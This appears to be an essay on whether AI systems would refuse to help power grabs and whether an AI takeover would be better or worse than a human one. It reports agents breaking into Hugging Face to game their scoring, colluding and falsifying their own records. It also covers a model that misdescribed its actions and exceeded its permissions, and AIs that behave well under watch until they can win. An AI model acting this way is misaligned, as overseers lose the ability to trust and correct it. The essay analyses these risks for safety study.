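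Some AI developers have begun to design for this problem. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, a document describing how it wants them to think and act. The constitution observes that people trying to seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, that refusals can stop them, and that AI could remove this check by making those others unnecessary. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" a power grab needs, and to refuse to help as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Carlsmith helped write the constitution.

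A written intention is only a start, because the company that trains a model to refuse can also train it not to, and a thief with a copy of the model might do the same. An AI may also be unable to tell what it is taking part in. If one copy schedules lorries, another drafts an emergency decree and a third monitors radio traffic, each task may look innocent. The clerks and drivers in past atrocities often saw only their own part too, but they could talk to one another after work, which copies of an AI might not be able to do.

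*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nils Köbis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) used the private die-roll task. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Other participants had a machine report for them. About 75% of those who gave it explicit rules were honest, compared with no more than about 16% of those who only set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit. Cheating seems to be easier when people never have to put the instruction into words. Similarly, players in an earlier experiment took more money when they could avoid learning what it cost a stranger.

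The researchers then had participants write instructions in plain language, and gave these instructions to human agents and to large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. People didn't consistently ask machines for more cheating than they asked of humans, but the machines were more likely to comply. Across this task and another about reporting income for tax, human agents carried out fully dishonest instructions roughly 25% to 40% of the time, and the models roughly 60% to 95%. Warnings that cheating was wrong reduced the models' compliance, and an explicit ban on misreporting in that specific task worked best, but some cheating usually remained.

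The experiment used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The stakes were also low, and a model that will exaggerate a die roll might still refuse to plan a massacre. Milgram's experiments showed that people don't reliably refuse harmful orders either. Still, the result is evidence against the hope that AI systems already resist orders as much as human subordinates do.

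Copies of one model are also more likely than a group of people to all refuse or all comply. Suppose that a plot needs 100 officials, and that each has an independent 5% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that at least one does so is over 99%. If 100 copies of a single model replace them, and there is a 5% chance that training has made that model refuse and expose the plot, the chance of exposure is only 5%. This correlation can also benefit the public. If developers succeed in making a model that reliably refuses, all 100 copies will refuse at once, and none will need to see another refuse first. Real copies are neither fully independent nor identical in their responses, since a change of wording can turn a refusal into compliance. A plotter can exploit this by rephrasing the order and trying again on a copy that, unlike an officer who has just refused, doesn't remember the first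 attempt.

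## What human goodness tells us about AI systems

A developer who trains an AI model to refuse harmful orders can't easily tell whether the model cares about the people its refusals would protect. Humans may offer some evidence, because they also learn much of what they care about, and many become kind. Some writers conclude that training could make machines kind too. Tom Davidson goes further and suggests that people might be better off if an AI seized control of the world than if a human did.

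### Loving one's grandmother

A baby's genes build a brain that can learn and that enjoys some things, such as warmth and sweet food. The genes contain no information about who her grandmother is, but within a few years the child loves her and gets upset when her grandmother is in pain.

In *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment* (2022), the AI researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argue that anyone who wants an AI to care about people should find out how humans come to care about each other. Evolutionary accounts explain why human brains came to learn kindness. Turner and Pope want to know how one brain learns it in one lifetime, which is closer to training a model. A commenter on *The curious case of pretty good human inner/outer alignment* compares this approach to that of the Wright brothers, who studied birds but didn't have to breed them.

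Developers would also like AI systems to learn, as humans do, to care about things other than reward. Many worry that a powerful AI will instead seize control of whatever signal rewards it and ignore everything else. Most people would refuse a lifetime of bliss if someone they loved had to die for it, so they must have come to care about that person and not only about the pleasure of their company.

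The post starts from everyday examples. People adopt children, pay for malaria nets for strangers and want tigers to survive in forests they will never visit. They have also become far more capable than their ancestors without losing these concerns, which suggests that a mind can grow more powerful and stay kind. The author admits there may be a less flattering explanation, since no human has ever been able to kill everyone.

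One reader objected that humans show how badly training can work. Natural selection "trained" men to spread their genes, yet almost none donate to sperm banks, where a man can father hundreds of children for little more than the cost of travel. Developers play the role of natural selection for AI systems, which might likewise end up with aims that differ from the ones developers rewarded.

Turner and Pope's supporters can accept this, because people are also kinder to distant strangers than natural selection rewarded them for being. But people approve of that kindness because they share it. If an AI departed just as far from its training, people couldn't count on liking the result.

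### How far is the average person from a saint?

Some people are much kinder to the powerless than others, and one commenter sees this as a reason for optimism about AI. Picking the kindest person out of 1,000 takes about ten yes-or-no answers' worth of information, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Picking the kindest out of a billion takes about 30. Training puts far more information than that into a model, so even if only one person in a billion could be trusted with great power, developers might need only a small adjustment to make a model that trustworthy.

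Selecting the kindest person is difficult because someone has to recognise them. Suppose that how kind people look depends equally on how kind they are and how good they are at seeming kind, and that these two traits are unrelated and follow bell curves. The kindest-looking person in a billion would be about 4.2 standard deviations kinder than average, but also about 4.2 standard deviations better than average at seeming kind. Selection helps a lot in this example, but it favours the ability to seem kind as much as kindness itself.

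Turner and Pope's best evidence is that people care about the powerless at all. Parents have almost complete power over their baby, and most love it. Kin selection can explain that love, but not the love of adoptive parents or why some people give up meat for animals they have never met. So a learning process can produce a mind that cares about creatures that can do nothing for it. But the process isn't reliable, since most people who love their dogs also eat pork.

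The comparison with flight is weaker. Early aviators could crash a glider, repair it and try again. Developers can do the same with a weak AI, but if they gave an AI unlimited power and were wrong about its character, they might not get a second attempt.

### Soares's four claims

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rejects the inference from people to AI. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), he grants that sincere kindness helped human ancestors win allies and have more children. He then gives four reasons why training might not produce kindness in a machine.

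1. Kindness is only one way to win allies. A reputation for honesty would also work, as would letting others inspect one's reasoning.
2. Human kindness depends on many details, such as how long people stay patient and what kinds of cheating make them angry. A very different mind would probably settle these details differently, and people might not recognise the result as kindness.
3. Empathy may depend on a quirk of the brain. People may understand others with the same machinery they use to understand themselves, so that imagining someone's pain hurts a little. An AI built differently could understand pain perfectly and feel nothing.
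4. Kindness may not survive reflection. An AI might notice that it cares about people in front of its camera but not about people far away. A human who noticed this might try to care about everyone, while the AI might stop caring about anyone.

Under the second claim, Soares remarks that power corrupts humans and a slightly different kind of power might corrupt an AI in a slightly different way. People have had thousands of years to learn how power corrupts humans. They expect rulers to enrich their relatives and lock up critics, so they invented audits, courts and term limits. If something with no human counterpart corrupted an AI, such as the number of copies of it running, nobody would know to watch for it. Soares offers no evidence that this would happen, and he concedes that his specific examples are implausible. He argues that a mind can differ from ours in a great many ways, and that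 kindness would have to survive all of them.

The first two claims seem weaker for today's AI than for an AI that had to invent its own way of getting along with others. Language models learn the details of kindness from a vast amount of human writing, much as face-drawing software learns from photographs that faces have noses. Developers can also reward kind answers directly, whereas natural selection favored kindness only when it led to more surviving children. These points do less to answer the third claim, because a swindler can also understand kindness very well without being kind.

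The fourth claim is the hardest to answer, partly because nobody knows what a far more capable AI would do with its own inconsistencies. It is also the least specific to machines, since people might disagree after long reflection too. One of Soares's own examples is a person who enjoys sneering at rivals, has a slight doubt about it and eventually reforms. A small part of someone's character can eventually change how they behave, and that part may be the better one.

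*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts that strange motives would make an AI harder to predict in new situations. But it cites, as some reassurance, how well current systems already handle situations that differ from their training. If alien drives are producing this good behaviour, then alien drives don't always lead to disaster. That is a fair reply to the view that only a human-like mind can behave well, but it gives much less evidence about how an AI would behave if it no longer needed people.

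### A human usurper or an AI one

In a *takeover*, one person, a small group or AI systems seize lasting control over the world. Davidson begins by comparing the average human with the average AI. He thinks models at the start of 2025 were much more patient, honest and selfless than people, and he attributes this to what each had been rewarded for. Selfishness often benefited our ancestors when they could get away with it, and it often benefits people during their own lives. Developers reward a model only for appearing helpful and decent, and they can monitor it far more closely than any parent can a child.

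But an average person doesn't seize the world, and perhaps an average AI wouldn't either, so the comparison should be between the people and the AI systems that would. Davidson draws two bell curves to show why this matters. The curve for AI systems is much wider because nobody knows what values future systems will have, whereas people's values vary within a fairly familiar range.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose we score values so that the average person gets 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and that anyone who scores below −2 would seize power if they could. Suppose also that the average AI has better values and scores 1.

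| | Average score | Standard deviation | Chance of scoring below −2 | Average score of those below −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 1 | 2.3% | −2.4 |
| AI systems, if we know their values well | 1 | 1 | 0.1% | −2.3 |
| AI systems, if we know little about their values | 1 | 3 | 16% | −3.6 |

In the last row, the average AI is kinder than the average person, but the AI that takes over is considerably worse than the human who does. This is because the AI curve is wider, so more of its area lies far below the cutoff. Even if today's models are kinder than people on average, an AI that took over might not be kinder than a human who did.

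Davidson then points out a flaw in his own account. Whether someone seizes power depends less on how good their aims are than on how much they respect the law and other people's rights. A reformer with admirable aims but no respect for rules might stage a coup that a nasty man who respected the constitution would not attempt.

We can put this into the example. Keep the same shares of people and AI systems that seize power, 2.3% and 16%, but now let them be the ones with the least respect for rules. On average, these people are 2.37 standard deviations below other people in that respect, and the AI systems are 1.53 below other AI systems. If respect for rules and good values have correlation r, the average score of those who take over is

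average score − r × standard deviation of scores × 2.37 (or 1.53 for AI systems)

| Correlation r | Humans who seize power | AI systems that seize power (wide curve) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | −3.6 |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | −1.7 |
| 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The answer flips at a correlation of about 0.45. Above that, the human is the better ruler, and below it the AI is.

The correlation may also differ between people and AI systems. Davidson expects a human who seizes the world to be self-obsessed and have dark traits, which would make the correlation high for people. It could be lower for AI, because developers may succeed in giving a system good values but fail to make it accept human control. If r were 0.6 for people and 0.3 for AI systems, the AI would score much better, at −0.4 against −1.4. Nobody has measured either correlation, though, and the argument depends more on them than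 on how polite today's chatbots are.

### Sadists, blunderers and software engineers

Davidson has other reasons to fear a human ruler. People can be sadistic or vengeful, whereas an AI with alien aims would have no reason to torture anyone. He also thinks an AI able to seize the world would be too clever to make certain catastrophic mistakes, such as mishandling threats from rivals, though he admits that a human advised by an AI could avoid them too.

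Davidson's most important doubt concerns how developers will train later systems. Models learned their good manners largely from people who rated their answers. Developers are running out of text to train on, so more of the training may consist of long tasks, such as programming, that a computer marks. Davidson suggests that these tasks could instil a drive to make progress every minute, avoid anything unnecessary and finish before time runs out. An AI ruler with such drives might waste most of the future, though Davidson expects some of the decency to remain. He proposes training AI systems that write code in a simulated company, with colleagues and customers, so that they also practise treating people well.

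He ends up leaning toward the view that an AI takeover would be less bad, but he invites criticism.

### Easy worlds and hard worlds

Replying to Davidson on LessWrong, a commenter called evhub thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. An AI takeover would itself be evidence that alignment is hard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 70% chance that alignment is easy, and that an AI takeover has a 2% chance of happening if alignment is easy and a 40% chance if it is hard. If an AI does take over, the chance that alignment was hard rises from 30% to about 90%. The polite models of 2025 would then be a poor guide to how the AI in power would behave, because they came from a stage of training at which good behaviour was easier to produce.

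Other readers argued that an AI is more likely than a human to kill everyone, because hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out, and even a tyrant usually wants to be loved or feared by other people. One reader answered that no human has ever been able to do without everyone else. Hitler treated his inner circle well because he needed them, and if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with machines he liked better, he might have killed nearly everybody. A dictator might also find AI companions funnier and more attractive than human ones.

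I think the first side has the stronger argument, though a tyrant who wants an audience could still kill most people. As one reader pointed out, life can improve later as long as some people survive, and extinction rules that out.

Another reader hoped that a human dictator would care mostly about nearby events and leave distant galaxies alone. But many people have strong and ugly opinions about how everyone should live, and those who want the wicked to suffer forever would presumably want the same in other galaxies.

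### Seven hundred agents

Davidson started from the premise that current models are nicer than people. He was describing systems that mostly answered questions, but by 2026 companies were using AI *agents*, which work on long tasks with little supervision.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI examining the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public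 could already use.

OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could pass anyway. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realised that this was unethical and outside their instructions. They joined in because they thought it would be useful to the group and were inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own task to find out something that would help the others.

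We would call that last part generous in a person. It resembles the loyalty of the policemen at Józefów, who didn't want to leave a horrible job to their comrades, although the harm here was incomparably smaller. Like people, an AI can evidently learn to cooperate without learning to care about outsiders.

The 700 were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, but most of the others never found the message board, so they weren't tempted in the same way. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. At least one refused, and a reader of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* asked for that agent's name so that people could honour it.

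One of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A reader there suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to finish its task, and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator can help with that. This sounds a lot like the drives Davidson feared from automatically marked training. But the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done anything worse. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

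On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to exceed its permissions without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model also gave up less often on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

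These incidents don't show that AI systems are worse than people. A human contractor given an impossible assignment would be very unlikely to break into another company, but he could go to prison for it. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI agents are not bound by the social norms and institutions that constrain people. To compare dispositions fairly, we would have to know what the contractor would do if no law applied to him and hundreds of colleagues were already breaking in. Milgram's experiments give some reason to think he might join them.

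But Davidson's premise no longer seems safe to assume in general. A model can be more patient than any human in conversation and still cheat, mislead people or overstep its instructions on a long task. Seizing the world would be a very long task, so his comparison depends on how models behave on long tasks rather than in conversation.

### The cashier again

An AI company can record almost everything its models do. Davidson sees this as an advantage, since developers can catch bad behaviour and train it away. But it also makes a clean record weaker evidence of a model's own values. One reader compared AI models to restaurant chains, which often treat customers better than a family restaurant does because they have more reputation to lose. Good service at a chain is better evidence of how it is managed than of what the waiter thinks of his customers.

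A clean record might be no evidence that a sufficiently clever AI is good. One reader argued that such a system would behave perfectly during training whatever it wanted, because that is the best way to reach almost any goal, and would stop only when it could win. A kind AI and a ruthless one would then have the same record. Bad conduct is more informative, because an agent that does wrong while its developers are recording it has failed the easiest of the three tests of goodness and is unlikely to do better with real power.

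People who oversee AI systems also need records that the systems can't alter. Some of the agents in the July incident looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, apparently to fool the automatic scorer rather than any human. Wijk and colleagues found small experimental falsifications in about 7% of the records they examined.

Developers have one advantage over anyone who studies people. They can give an AI something close to Glaucon's ring by staging a situation in which it seems able to do wrong unseen, and they can repeat the test as often as they like. Suppose a ruthless AI has a 90% chance of recognising each staged temptation and behaving well. If these chances are independent, it will almost certainly misbehave in at least one of 100 tests, since its chance of passing them all is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. But suppose all the tests share a flaw that reveals they are staged,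 and there is a 90% chance that the AI has noticed it. Then it has a 90% chance of passing every test, however many the developers run.

Results also vary with the test. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* lists several improvements in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released before the model it shelved, including safer behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk situations. But the commentary argues against drawing conclusions about alignment from tests of ordinary use. Mint reports that, in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

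Readers of Davidson's note also argued over whether a model such as Claude is kind or only plays a kind character. One said that someone who plays a role in every relevant situation has become that person. This seems right about people too. A woman who behaves honestly all her life, watched and unwatched, is honest, even if she privately doubts it. Another reader pointed out that having just taken over the world is unlike any situation in the record, which is also true for every human whose good character we might want to rely on.
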